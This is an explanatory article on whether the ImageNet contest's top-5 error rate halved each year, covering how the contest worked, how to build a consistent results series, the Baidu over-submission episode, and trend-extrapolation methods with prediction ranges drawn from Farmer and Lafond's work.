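# Forecasting image-recognition contest results by assuming the error rate halves every year

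## The ImageNet contest and the claim that its error halved each year

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC, or the ImageNet contest) ran once a year from 2010 to 2017. Research teams entered programs that name an object in a photograph, and the organisers ranked the programs by how often they were wrong. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.66% in 2014, and some observers began forecasting results with the halving rule, which predicts that next year's best error rate will be half of this year's.

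Forecasting that the error rate will halve every year is about the simplest form of trend extrapolation, the practice of predicting a quantity by assuming it will keep changing as it has so far. The ImageNet contest is well suited to studying this practice because the scores are public, all the teams in a given year faced the same test, and each year's results could be used to check the last forecast.

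### How the contest worked

The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures filed under some 22,000 noun categories. The organisers chose 1,000 of these categories for the contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), who include the organisers, describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they collected the pictures. They searched for each category's name and synonyms on image search engines, in several languages, and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the thing. They kept a picture only if enough workers agreed that it did.

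Some of the ImageNet contest's categories are very specific. From 2012, they included 120 breeds of dog. PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which the organisers modelled theirs, had 20 categories in total, one of which was "dog". The ImageNet list changed in 2011 and 2012, and then the categories and test images stayed the same through 2014.

From 2012, each team received about 1.28 million labelled training images, 50,000 labelled validation images for checking its own work, and 100,000 unlabelled test images. A team trained its program on the first set, ran it on the test images and uploaded the answers to the organisers' server, which compared them with the correct labels. The organisers released the 2010 test labels after that round but have kept the later ones secret. The secrecy matters for measuring a trend in the scores, because a team that could see the labels could adjust its program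 to those particular photographs and score well without having built a better program.

The contest later added two tasks: drawing a box around one object of each named category, and finding every object in a picture. The halving claim applies only to the original naming task.

### Five guesses or one

Each photograph has exactly one correct label, since labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. A program's top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of its five guesses matches the label. An error of 6.66% on 100,000 images means about 6,660 misses. Guessing five different categories at random would give an error of 99.5%, which one team also scored in 2014.

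Top-1 error, a stricter measure, is the share of test images for which the program's first guess is wrong. The organisers computed both top-1 and top-5 error in the early rounds, found that they ranked the entries in the same order, and used only top-5 from 2012.

Top-1 and top-5 error can fall at different rates, however, even when they rank entries in the same order. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Microsoft Research, compares its new networks with the one the same group built for the 2014 round, using one testing procedure on the validation images. Top-1 error fell from 29.68% to 24.27% and top-5 error from 10.95% to 7.38%, which works out to relative drops of 18% and 33%. A forecast that the error will halve therefore has to name the measure, which for this contest is top-5.

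### What a constant halving looks like

Suppose the best error is 16% in some year and halves every year after that.

| Year | Error | Accuracy | Gain on the year before | Log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | – | 4 |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 8 points | 3 |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 4 points | 2 |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 2 points | 1 |

The error ratio is each year's error divided by the previous year's, and here it is always 0.5. After *n* years the error is 16% × 0.5ⁿ. This decline is called exponential because the number of years is in the exponent. An exponential decline can also be slow, as when an error shrinks by 3% of its value every year. The halving error never reaches zero, because half of a positive number is still positive.

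The last two columns show why people looking at the same results can disagree about whether progress is slowing. The yearly gains shrink from 8 to 4 to 2 percentage points, but the log error (the logarithm of the error rate) falls in a straight line, by exactly 1 each year. In an earlier post, the blogger srconstantin had described image recognition as "slowing down" because the yearly gains in accuracy were getting smaller. In *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), srconstantin conceded that accuracy has to flatten out as it nears 100%, however good the research is, and that the negative log of the error rate is the more meaningful measure.

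Doubling a score also doesn't necessarily halve the error. In the task of finding every object, the winning score nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014, from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100, but the distance to a perfect score shrank by only a little over a quarter, from 77.4 to 56.1.

### The forecast of 3%

An argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, includes a plain statement of the halving rule. In about February 2015, a user started a thread there called *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, with predictions for speech, language, vision and robotics over the next five to ten years. Sceptical replies followed. One was that vision research would produce no big commercial success based on dramatic scientific improvement. Another was that computers don't beat people at any everyday vision task, because papers with "better than human" results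 typically show only that a program scores higher than the rate at which human labellers agree with one another.

A commenter replied that the winner of the 2014 contest had an error of 6.66%, that a person who took the same test after much practice and with reference images to hand had estimated his own error at 5.1%, and that a new paper had reported 4.94%. The commenter added that the winners of recent contests had "consistently halved" the previous year's best error, and concluded that the 2015 contest should bring the error down to 3%.

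Half of 6.66% is 3.33%, so the forecast follows the halving rule with some rounding. Half of 4.94% would have been about 2.5%. The 4.94% figure comes from a paper by He and colleagues, who combined six networks and sent the answers to the contest's own server. Their figure is therefore comparable with the winner's, although they obtained it between two rounds of the contest and outside the competition. It lends the forecast some support. An error that halves in a year falls to about 71% of its value in half a year, which would take 6.66% to 4.7%, and the 4.94% result, roughly half a year after the 2014 results, was close to that.

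The commenter was less accurate about the past, because the error rate had not "consistently halved" each year. Russakovsky and colleagues report that it fell by a factor of 4.2 between 2010 and 2014, whereas four annual halvings would have reduced it by a factor of 16. Even between 2012, when the test images stopped changing, and 2014, it fell by a factor of 2.4 rather than the 4 that two halvings would give.

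The idea seems to come from the most recent step, though, when the error fell from 11.7% to 6.7% and the organisers wrote that it was "almost halved". Contest participants were less exact with the press. According to *Computer Eyesight Gets a Lot More Accurate*, a short news item from NYU Center for Data Science in August 2014, they said error rates had been "cut in half over the last year". Both descriptions cover a single year, but the claim in the forum thread covers several. It appears there twice, the second time as a fall "by half every year for the past few years".

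Commenters in the thread raised two objections with quite different consequences. One commenter questioned whether the labels were good enough for an error of 3% to mean anything, arguing that past some point teams are only fitting their programs to mistakes in the answer key, and the field needs a new benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or images on which researchers score and compare systems). If that is right, the error may stop falling, or may keep falling for reasons unrelated to recognising objects. The organisers' own check found 5 wrong labels in 1,500 test images, about 0.3%, which leaves a fair amount of room for improvement below 3%.

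The other objection was that the score is weak evidence about everyday vision. The human's mistakes came largely from dog breeds and an unfamiliar list of categories, while the programs failed on small, half-hidden or oddly lit things that people recognise without effort. This objection doesn't affect the forecast itself, since the contest could produce exactly 3% and the sceptics could still be right about household robots. But it casts doubt on the commenter's further prediction that within a few years computers would "mop up humans on all vision tasks". Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful about their own result, and wrote that it did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

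### What a forecaster has to settle

The forum comment went from the past results to 3% in one sentence, leaving out some choices that a proper forecast requires.

The forecast depends on which results are counted. Counting only contest winners gives one result per year, with the same rules for every entrant. If papers that appear between contests also count, the best error in February 2015 was 4.94%, which gives the halving rule a different starting point. Some teams also entered programs trained on extra images, so a forecaster has to choose whether to include those. In 2012 the winning team, from the University of Toronto, had an error of 16.4% with the official images alone and 15.3% with additional ones. Either choice is defensible only if it is kept throughout the series, because a switch partway through can look like progress.

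The forecast also depends on which curve one fits to past results. If the error rate falls from 8% to 4%, a straight line through the error rates puts the next result at 0%. A straight line through their logarithms, which is equivalent to the halving rule here, gives 2%, and one through their reciprocals (1 divided by the error rate) gives about 2.7%. Two points fit all three lines equally well, and a few more may not settle which is right. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, treats the shape of the curve before 2012 as "entirely ambiguous". AlexNet, the network with which the Toronto team won in 2012, counts as a jump of 3 years of progress at the earlier rate if one measures raw error, 4 years on the log scale and 6 years on the reciprocal scale.

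A forecast also needs a range in which the next result should fall with a stated probability. The commenter gave only "3%", so it is unclear whether a result of 3.8% would have made the forecast right or wrong. The random choice of test photographs adds very little uncertainty. With 100,000 images, Russakovsky and colleagues put the 2014 winner's error between 6.40% and 6.92% at 99.9% confidence. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much the best program improves each year, and the contest had produced only four year-to-year changes by the time of the forecast.

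The trend could break if methods stop improving, if the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels, or if the organisers change the test or stop holding it. A ratio calculated from past error rates can't show whether any of these will happen, so a forecaster has to look into them separately.

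## Collecting the results into one series

To check the halving claim, the series uses each year's lowest top-5 error on the contest's test images among entries trained only on the images the organisers provided. Russakovsky and colleagues give these scores for 2010 to 2014, and the rest come from the organisers' results pages for each round.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
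| 2010 | NEC Labs America and partners | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 0.91 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.42% | 0.64 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 0.71 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.66% | 0.57 |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.567% | 0.54 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.991% | 0.84 |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.251% | 0.75 |

The error rate did not halve in any year. It came closest to halving in 2015, when Microsoft's error was 237 photographs out of 100,000 above the 3.33% that a halving required. When the forum commenter forecast 3% early that year, only the latest of the known year-to-year ratios, 0.57, was close to one half. Over all seven steps the error rate fell by a factor of 12.5, whereas seven halvings would have cut it by a factor of 128.

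### Copying the right number

The results pages rank the same entries in more than one way, so it is easy to copy the wrong row. ImageNet's 2017 page first sorts the entries by how well they drew boxes around objects. The top team on that list had a naming error of 3.413%, and anyone who copied that figure would record a rise from the year before, with an error ratio of 1.14. WMW, the team with the lowest naming error, is well down the list because it submitted no boxes.

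Rounding also matters once the errors are small. The organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), plot the errors for 2014 and 2015 as 0.07 and 0.036. These give a ratio of 0.51, which looks like a halving, but the unrounded errors give 0.54. The slides put the last two yearly falls at 16.7% and 23.3%, which match the rounded errors. The unrounded errors give 16.1% and 24.7%.

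A third mistake is to use an error rate from the validation images, whose labels every team had, instead of the test images. The two rates are usually close. One 2015 entry from Qualcomm had 4.84% on the validation images and 4.873% on the test images. But another entry on ImageNet's page for that year had 7.03% on the validation images and 7.502% on the test images, a gap nearly as large as the improvement from the 2015 winner to the 2016 winner.

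### The test changed until 2012

The first two scores come from different tests. In 2010 the organisers chose categories at random from ImageNet and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they introduced the box-drawing task and changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping ones like "New Zealand beach" because it is hard to say where a beach begins and ends. They also cut the number of test images from 150,000 to 100,000. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with dog breeds. Only 639 categories appear in all of the first five contests.

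Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the scores as comparable, because every contest had 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million training images. That seems fair for the overall fall from 28.2% to 6.66%, but less convincing for a change from one year to the next. The error fell by only 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and replacing a third of the categories could have caused some of that drop or hidden a larger improvement.

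Xerox, the 2011 winner, saw its error rise from 25.8% to 27.06% in 2012. A laboratory is unlikely to have got worse at the task, so the 2012 test was probably a little harder for its kind of program. Dividing Toronto's 16.42% by Xerox's score on the same 2012 photographs gives a ratio of 0.61 for that year instead of 0.64. The evidence for a harder test is weak, since the two Xerox teams had only one member in common and their programs may have differed.

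The problem largely goes away from 2012, when the data stopped changing. Park and colleagues report 1,431,167 images for the naming task in 2017, the same total as in 2012. A cautious forecaster could therefore drop the first two ratios and keep the five from 2013 on. In early 2015, though, that would have left only two ratios to forecast from, 0.71 and 0.57.

### Outside training images

Until 2013 the rules allowed only the official training images. In 2014 the organisers created a separate track for entries trained on additional images, because they had found it increasingly hard to say what counts as outside data. For example, a program might have learned general visual features from a large pool of unlabelled pictures.

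| Year | Best error, provided images | Best error, outside images |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.42% | 15.32% |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 11.20% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 11.36% |
| 2016 | 2.991% | 2.991% |
| 2017 | 2.251% | 2.713% |

In 2012 and 2013 the winning team submitted both kinds of entry, and the extra images lowered its error by 1.1 and 0.54 points. In 2014 the outside column is much worse than the main one, because the strongest teams competed in the other track. A forecaster who followed only the outside column would have seen no progress between 2013 and 2014, when Google cut the main error by 43%. On ImageNet's page for 2016, the winning team has the same error, 2.991%, with and without additional annotations.

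Taking the better of the two columns each year would change the main series only modestly. The 2012 ratio would be 0.59 instead of 0.64, and the 2014 ratio would be 0.59 instead of 0.57. Switching columns partway distorts the series more. Going from 15.32% in 2012 to 11.74% in 2013 gives a ratio of 0.77, while going from 16.42% to 11.20% gives 0.68, although neither team's program differs between the two comparisons.

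The organisers seem to have made this kind of switch themselves. Russakovsky and colleagues write that they count only entries trained on the provided images, but when they calculate how far the box-drawing error has fallen since 2012, they start from 33.5%, Toronto's score with extra images, instead of 34.2%, its score without them. The difference barely affects their result, a fall by a factor of 1.3.

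### Results from between the contests

Microsoft's 4.94% came from the automatic server that the organisers kept open to researchers all year. In early 2015 Google also reported 4.82%, using batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a network.

These measurements don't fit a series with one result per contest, though there is a case for counting them because they were made on the contest's own photographs. Adding Google's figure splits the step from 6.66% to 3.567% into two, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.74. Someone who read those as yearly ratios would think that progress had slowed, but multiplied together they give the same 0.54.

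Published results are also selected differently from contest results. Researchers tend to announce a new error rate when it beats the old one, so a series of records can only go down. A contest winner can do worse than the previous year's winner, and a forecaster needs a series in which the error rate can rise.

### The Baidu submissions

There is another reason to be careful with results from the server. In May 2015 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, claimed an error of 4.58% for a system called Deep Image. For a few weeks this was the lowest published error on the test, below both Microsoft's and Google's.

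The organisers allowed each team two submissions a week, or just under 50 between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. On 2 June 2015 they announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in that period, including more than 40 times in one five-day stretch in March. They said that the team's results might not be directly comparable with those of other teams, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team apologised, and Baidu dismissed its leader later that month.

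The limit exists because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels. If a team tries many small variations of a program and keeps the one that scores best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck with these particular photographs. The organisers had considered running teams' software themselves, but thought this infeasible with so many test images. So they limited the submissions and relied on teams to respect the limit. In the January 2015 version of their paper, Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that they had never had a problem with researchers abusing the server, although the Baidu submissions had by then been going on for over a month.

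By a rough calculation, chance variation in a score on 100,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points when the error is near 4.6%. If a team submitted 200 equally good programs whose scores varied independently, the lowest error would be about 0.18 points below the average by luck alone. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. Versions of the same program tend to fail on the same photographs, which reduces the benefit of luck. But a team that uses each score to decide what to try next can gain more than one that picks the best of 200. The 4.58% score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Baidu had a better program.

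The Baidu case matters less for the halving claim than it did for the ranking. Even 0.24 points is small compared with the 3.1 points by which the winning error fell between 2014 and 2015. If the series had used Baidu's figure instead of Google's, the ratio for the first half of that step would have been 0.69 rather than 0.72.

### Chance in the photographs and in the teams

A program that missed 6,660 of 100,000 photographs would have missed a few more or a few fewer if the organisers had collected different ones. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated this variation with the bootstrap, which uses the test set as a stand-in for new photographs. They drew 100,000 photographs at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some came up several times and others never. They scored the program on that draw, repeated this at least 20,000 times, and kept the range containing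 the middle 99.9% of the scores.

The uncertainty ranges for the winners' error rates are 16.04–16.80% for 2012, 11.41–12.08% for 2013 and 6.40–6.92% for 2014. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion reproduces the 2014 range and gives about 3.37–3.76% for 2015, 2.81–3.17% for 2016 and 2.10–2.41% for 2017. No two of the six ranges overlap. Even the smallest yearly change, 0.58 points between 2015 and 2016, is about three times the distance from the 2015 score to the edge of its range.

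These ranges overstate the noise when forecasting the contest. The next program will be tested on the same photographs as the last one, so an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores in much the same way. The ranges are more useful for estimating how a program would do on new photographs.

A much larger source of chance is which teams enter. In 2012 the runner-up to Toronto had an error of 26.17%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Without Toronto's three-person team, the series would have shown no progress that year. Clarifai's 11.74% in 2013 would then have cut the error by more than half, if its researchers had still developed the same methods. That is doubtful, because they built on Toronto's.

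The second-placed teams give a rough check on how far the yearly ratios depend on the winner.

| Year | Runner-up's error | Ratio to previous runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 33.6% | – |
| 2011 | 31.0% | 0.92 |
| 2012 | 26.17% | 0.84 |
| 2013 | 12.95% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 7.32% | 0.57 |
| 2015 | 3.581% | 0.49 |
| 2016 | 3.031% | 0.85 |
| 2017 | 2.481% | 0.82 |

The runner-up's error halved in 2013 and again in 2015. The big improvement of 2012 appears a year later in this series because other teams needed that long to adopt Toronto's approach. The 2015 result looks solid in both series, because the runner-up was only 14 photographs behind Microsoft. Both series show slower progress in 2016 and 2017. The runners-up's results make the halving claim somewhat more understandable than the winners' ratios alone do, but a forecaster in early 2015 would have seen only one halving among the runners-up.

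### Box-drawing and detection

The contest's two other tasks provide a further check, because mostly the same research groups worked on them with related methods. In the box-drawing task, which the organisers call localization, the program again gets five guesses. A guess counts as correct if the label is right and the area its box shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

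The task of finding every object, called detection, uses a shorter list of 200 categories. The organisers score it by mean average precision, which rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it gives false alarms. They calculate this score for each category and then average the results, so a perfect program would get 1. The distance from a perfect score can be compared with an error rate, so the last column below shows that distance divided by the previous year's.

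| Year | Localization error | Error ratio | Detection precision | Ratio of distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 42.5% | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 34.2% | 0.80 | – | – |
| 2013 | 29.9% | 0.87 | 0.23 | – |
| 2014 | 25.3% | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 2015 | 9.0% | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2016 | 7.7% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 2017 | 6.2% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Localization error fell by 13% to 20% in every year except 2015, when Microsoft cut it by 64%, so no constant ratio describes the series well. A halving rule would have predicted far too large a drop in five of the six years and too small a drop in 2015. The 2011 figure is the least reliable, because the task was then only a trial with two entries, and from 2012 the organisers left out the 3.5% of images in which it was unclear where one object ended and the next began.

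The detection scores are harder to compare, especially those for 2013 and 2014. The organisers added 60,658 fully labelled training images in 2014, which gave that year's teams more to train on. Google's winning score of 0.44 also comes from the track that allowed outside data, since its program had trained on the images from the naming task too. The 2013 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, had used only the detection images.

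Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the contest, tried to separate the effect of more data from the effect of better methods. When the Amsterdam team's 2013 program was trained on the 2014 images with no other change, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 out of 100. Adding the naming-task images to the team's newer 2014 program raised its score from 32.0 to 35.4. They concluded that each addition of data raised the score by roughly 1 to 4 points, and that most of the 21-point rise came from better methods.

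A stricter comparison gives a smaller rise. The best 2014 program without outside data, from the National University of Singapore, scored 37.2, about 11 points above the retrained Amsterdam program. Better methods probably added between 11 and 21 points, because Google's program might well have beaten 37.2 without the extra images.

Using 37.2 for 2014 doesn't make that year's score fully comparable with 2015's either, because the 2015 list for provided data includes programs that had first trained on the 1,000 naming categories. In 2014, that kind of training had put Google in the outside-data track. The last two scores in the column also come from slightly different tests, because the organisers added 5,500 new test images for detection in 2017.

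## Fitting the trend and forecasting the next result

In early 2015 a forecaster had error rates from five contests, which fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.66% in 2014. The usual way to forecast the sixth is to draw a straight line through the known results and extend it by a year. The forecaster has to choose a scale for the vertical axis, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

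### Choosing a scale

The trend can be fitted to the raw error, its logarithm, its reciprocal or its log-odds. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of misses to correct answers, which is 6.66/93.34 for an error of 6.66%. For each scale, the table shows the result of extending the line through the 2010 and 2014 results.

| Scale | 2015 | 2017 | What a straight line implies near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
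| Raw error | 1.3% | −9.5% | The error reaches zero and turns negative |
| Log error | 4.6% | 2.3% | The error shrinks by the same fraction every year |
| Reciprocal of error | 5.6% | 4.2% | Each halving takes twice as long as the one before |
| Log-odds | 4.5% | 1.9% | Almost the same as log error |

The raw error fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would have reached zero a little over a year after the 2014 contest. AI Impacts also rejects this scale because going from 50% wrong to 49% is probably much easier than going from 2% to 1%, although both are one-point improvements.

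On the reciprocal scale, the error never reaches zero, but progress slows sharply. Halving the 6.66% error rate would take about 5 years, and halving it again would take more than 10. Some tests have behaved roughly like this. On MNIST, a much older test in which programs read handwritten digits, the blogger srconstantin reported a best error of 0.7–0.8% in 1998, about 0.4% five years later and 0.21% within twenty years.

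Log error and log-odds barely differ when the error is small, because the share of correct answers is then close to 1 and dividing by it changes little. They differ more when the error is large. Extending the table's log-error line back to 2006 gives an impossible error of 119%, while log-odds always give an error between 0% and 100%. That would matter for a test on which programs start out failing most of the questions. For the ImageNet contest, log error does nearly as well and is easier to read, since a straight line means the error changes by the same factor each year.

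The scale also affects how unusual a past result looks, which is why AI Impacts gave three sizes for AlexNet's jump in 2012. The smallest, 3 years on the raw scale, can be reconstructed from the yearly falls in error. The error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year, which is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a jump of 2.9 years. The same steps give 4.1 years on the log scale and 5.7 on the reciprocal scale. All three are well below the 10 years that AI Impacts was looking for.

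All three figures depend on the change in error rate in a single earlier year, when the organisers also replaced a third of the categories. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 24.8% instead of 25.8%, the figures would have been about 1.5, 2.2 and 3.2 years. The estimate is therefore at least as sensitive to a change of one percentage point in the 2011 result as to the choice of scale.

### Why five results don't settle the shape

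srconstantin found that the error fell roughly in a straight line on a log scale from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012 when deep learning arrived. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven contest errors does account for 97% of their variation, but the break is harder to see. The log error fell by 0.45 in 2012, but by 0.57 in 2014 and 0.62 in 2015, so 2012 looks more like the start of a faster decline than a single drop.

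A good fit on the log scale doesn't rule out other scales. A straight line through the raw errors for the same seven years accounts for 95% of their variation. For the five results up to 2014, a straight line fits the raw errors better than their logarithms, accounting for 97.5% of the variation against 95.6%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because each measures variation on its own scale. But a forecaster who chose the scale by fit alone in early 2015 would have picked raw error, and would have predicted an error rate of 0.6% for that year and a negative one for the next.

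Other people did read image-recognition results this way. *The Instant Rise of Machine Intelligence?*, a blog post from December 2016, plotted the lowest published errors on five other image datasets and concluded that each fell linearly with time, typically by about 5 percentage points a year. The rates in its table vary widely, from 0.4 to 7.1 points a year. Errors may well fall linearly for a few years, but the line can't be extended far.

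Five results are weak evidence for choosing a scale because fitting a straight line takes two of them, one for its height and one for its slope. Five results therefore leave three to test the line, and three results leave only one. Considerable noise also makes any bend hard to detect. The log and reciprocal lines give forecasts for 2015 that differ by about 20%, and the contest's yearly changes typically differed from their average by about as much, so one ordinary good or bad year could make either scale look right.

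Curves that level off pose a similar problem. *Technological Forecasting*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, points out that you can't tell an exponential curve from the early part of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that eventually approaches a limit. An error rate that will level off at 2% can look exponential while it is still at 10%. So a forecaster has to choose the scale mainly by reasoning about the quantity, and log error is a sensible choice when the error rate is small but still well above any likely limit.

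### Five forecasts for 2015

Even on the log scale, different methods give different forecasts from the same results.

| Method | Results used | Forecast for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving rule | 2014 | 3.3% |
| Last error ratio repeated | 2013–2014 | 3.8% |
| Line fitted to log error | 2012–2014 | 4.4% |
| Average yearly log change | 2010–2014 | 4.6% |
| Line fitted to log error | 2010–2014 | 5.2% |

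The highest forecast is more than one and a half times the lowest, a difference of nearly 1,900 errors per 100,000 photographs. Microsoft's winning error rate of 3.567% fell between the first two forecasts.

The halving rule uses only the 2014 result, because its ratio of 0.5 comes from outside the series. Repeating the last ratio, 0.57, uses an observed change, but it treats the year with the largest proportional improvement so far as typical. If 2014 was a lucky year, the forecast depends on the next year being equally lucky.

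The two fitted lines differ because the longer one includes the slow first step, when the error fell by only 9%. A forecaster could leave that step out because the test changed that year, or keep it because slow years can happen again.

The last two methods use the same five results and nearly the same rate of decline, but their forecasts are more than half a percentage point apart because they start from different errors for 2014. The average-change method starts from the actual error, 6.66%. The fitted line starts from 7.5%, because it runs as close as possible to all five points and need not pass through any of them. The fitted line therefore gives the higher forecast, even though it is slightly steeper.

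The better starting point depends on why the 2014 result was below the line. If Google had a good year, the next result should move back towards the line. If Google had found better methods, other teams could adopt them and the gain would last. The second explanation seems to fit the contest better, since Clarifai built on Toronto's methods in 2013 and the runners-up caught up with each advance within about a year. This favours the average-change method over the line fitted to the same years.

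### A random walk with drift

None of the five forecasts includes a range. The average-change method can produce one if the forecaster treats the log error as a random walk with drift. In this model, each value is the previous value plus a random change, and the average change (the drift) is not zero, so the series tends to move in one direction.

The first step is to take the natural logarithm of each year's error rate and subtract the previous year's logarithm. If the error rate halves, the difference is −0.69.

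| Step | Error ratio | Log change | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 0.91 | −0.089 | +0.272 |
| 2011 to 2012 | 0.64 | −0.452 | −0.091 |
| 2012 to 2013 | 0.71 | −0.335 | +0.025 |
| 2013 to 2014 | 0.57 | −0.567 | −0.206 |

The mean of the *n* = 4 changes is *m* = −0.36, which corresponds to an error ratio of 0.70 and a halving time of about 1.9 years.

The central forecast for the next log error is the last log error plus *m*. The logarithm of 6.66 is 1.896, and adding −0.361 gives 1.535, which is the logarithm of 4.64. So the forecast for 2015 is 4.64%, with an equal chance of a higher or lower result. *Some simple forecasting methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that this method is the same as drawing a line between the first and last observations and extending it. The results for 2011, 2012 and 2013 therefore don't affect the central forecast.

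They do affect the range, through the spread *s* of the yearly changes. The squares of the four distances in the last column add up to 0.125. Dividing by *n* − 1 = 3 and taking the square root gives *s* = 0.20.

For a forecast *h* years ahead, two things can go wrong. Each coming year brings its own random change, with a variance of *s*². If these changes are independent, their variances add up to *s*²*h*. The true average change may also differ from the estimate *m*. An average of *n* changes has a variance of *s*²/*n*, and the forecaster applies the same mistaken average in each of the *h* years, so the mistake grows *h* times and its variance *h*² times. The total is

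variance = *s*²(*h* + *h*²/*n*).

For 2015, *h* is 1 and the variance is 0.0418 × 1.25 = 0.052. Its square root, 0.23, is the standard deviation of the forecast on the log scale.

Four changes give only a rough idea of the spread, so the forecaster should use Student's *t* distribution, which allows for this. With *n* − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, a 90% range extends 2.35 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution with a known spread. The range is therefore 1.535 ± 0.54, or 2.7% to 7.9% after converting back from logarithms.

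This is a wide range for a forecast one year ahead. It includes all five forecasts in the earlier table and the no-change forecast of 6.66%. By this method, the 2015 error had about a 12% chance of being at most half the 2014 error, and about an 11% chance of being higher than the 2014 error. The forum commenter's 3% was possible but unlikely on this evidence.

*Prediction intervals*, another chapter of the same online textbook, divides *h* by the number of observations, here 5, instead of the number of changes used in the formula above. The range stays the same to one decimal place.

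Leaving out the first change makes much more difference. With only the three changes since 2011, the central forecast falls to 4.2% and the range narrows to 2.9–6.3%, because those three changes happen to be similar. The added precision is suspect, since it comes from discarding the one year that didn't fit the pattern.

The central forecast for 2017, three years after the last known result, is 6.66% × 0.70³, or 2.26% without rounding the ratio. WMW scored 2.251%, but so close a match is little evidence that the method is precise, since its 90% range for 2017 runs from 0.75% to 6.8%.

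### How the method performed on other technologies

The formula for the range assumes that the yearly changes are independent and all drawn from the same normal distribution, and four changes are too few to test this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the same method on the costs of many technologies, most with longer records than the contest's.

They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals, milk and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, which left 53. Then they used hindcasting, which means picking a date in the past and forecasting later years whose results are already known. Each forecast used only the five yearly changes before its starting date. Repeating this for every possible starting year, up to 20 years ahead, gave them 6,391 forecasts to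 check.

A miss of 10% means something different for milk, whose cost changes slowly, than for DNA sequencing. So Farmer and Lafond divided each miss by the spread of that technology's recent cost changes. This let them pool all the technologies and compare the misses with the formula.

The squared misses grew with the forecast horizon much as *h* + *h*²/*n* predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted throughout. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, which here means that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another fast year. Once they allowed for a moderate amount of autocorrelation, the same for every technology, the sizes of the misses matched the theory well. However, they chose that amount to fit the misses, and averaging estimates from the separate technologies gave a much smaller one. They acknowledge that their series are too short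 to estimate it for each technology.

If the contest behaves like these technologies, the 90% range for its 2015 error rate is also too narrow. Doubling the variance widens the range by a factor of about 1.4 on the log scale, giving roughly 2.2% to 9.9%.

Their data also provide a check on the spread of 0.20, which came from just four changes. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line for this relationship predicts a spread of 0.29 for a technology improving as fast as the contest error. Laser diodes, whose cost fell at the same average rate, also had a spread of 0.29. Treating 0.29 as known and using the normal multiplier gives a range of 2.7% to about 8%, almost the same as before. So the contest's yearly changes may have been a little more regular than expected for such fast progress, but the range based on the *t* distribution was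 already wide enough to allow for that.

Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more past changes, up to 16, the most for which they report full results. This is a reason to use all the contest results instead of only the last two or three. The reason is weaker when the older results come from a different test, as the first two did.

They also defend starting the forecast from the last result, reporting that random walks were more accurate on average than fitted lines, especially over short periods. A one-year forecast is the shortest possible for a yearly contest, so this finding further supports 4.6% over 5.2%.

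The study has two limits as a guide to contest results. It covers costs, not error rates, and while wrong labels put a lower limit on the error rate, nothing similar limits how far the price of a transistor can fall. Farmer and Lafond also chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, including the years they went on to forecast. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had gone up, which a real forecaster couldn't have known in advance. Their tests therefore probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

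Extrapolating from something other than time may not improve a forecast much. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and others compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, the total amount of a product made so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

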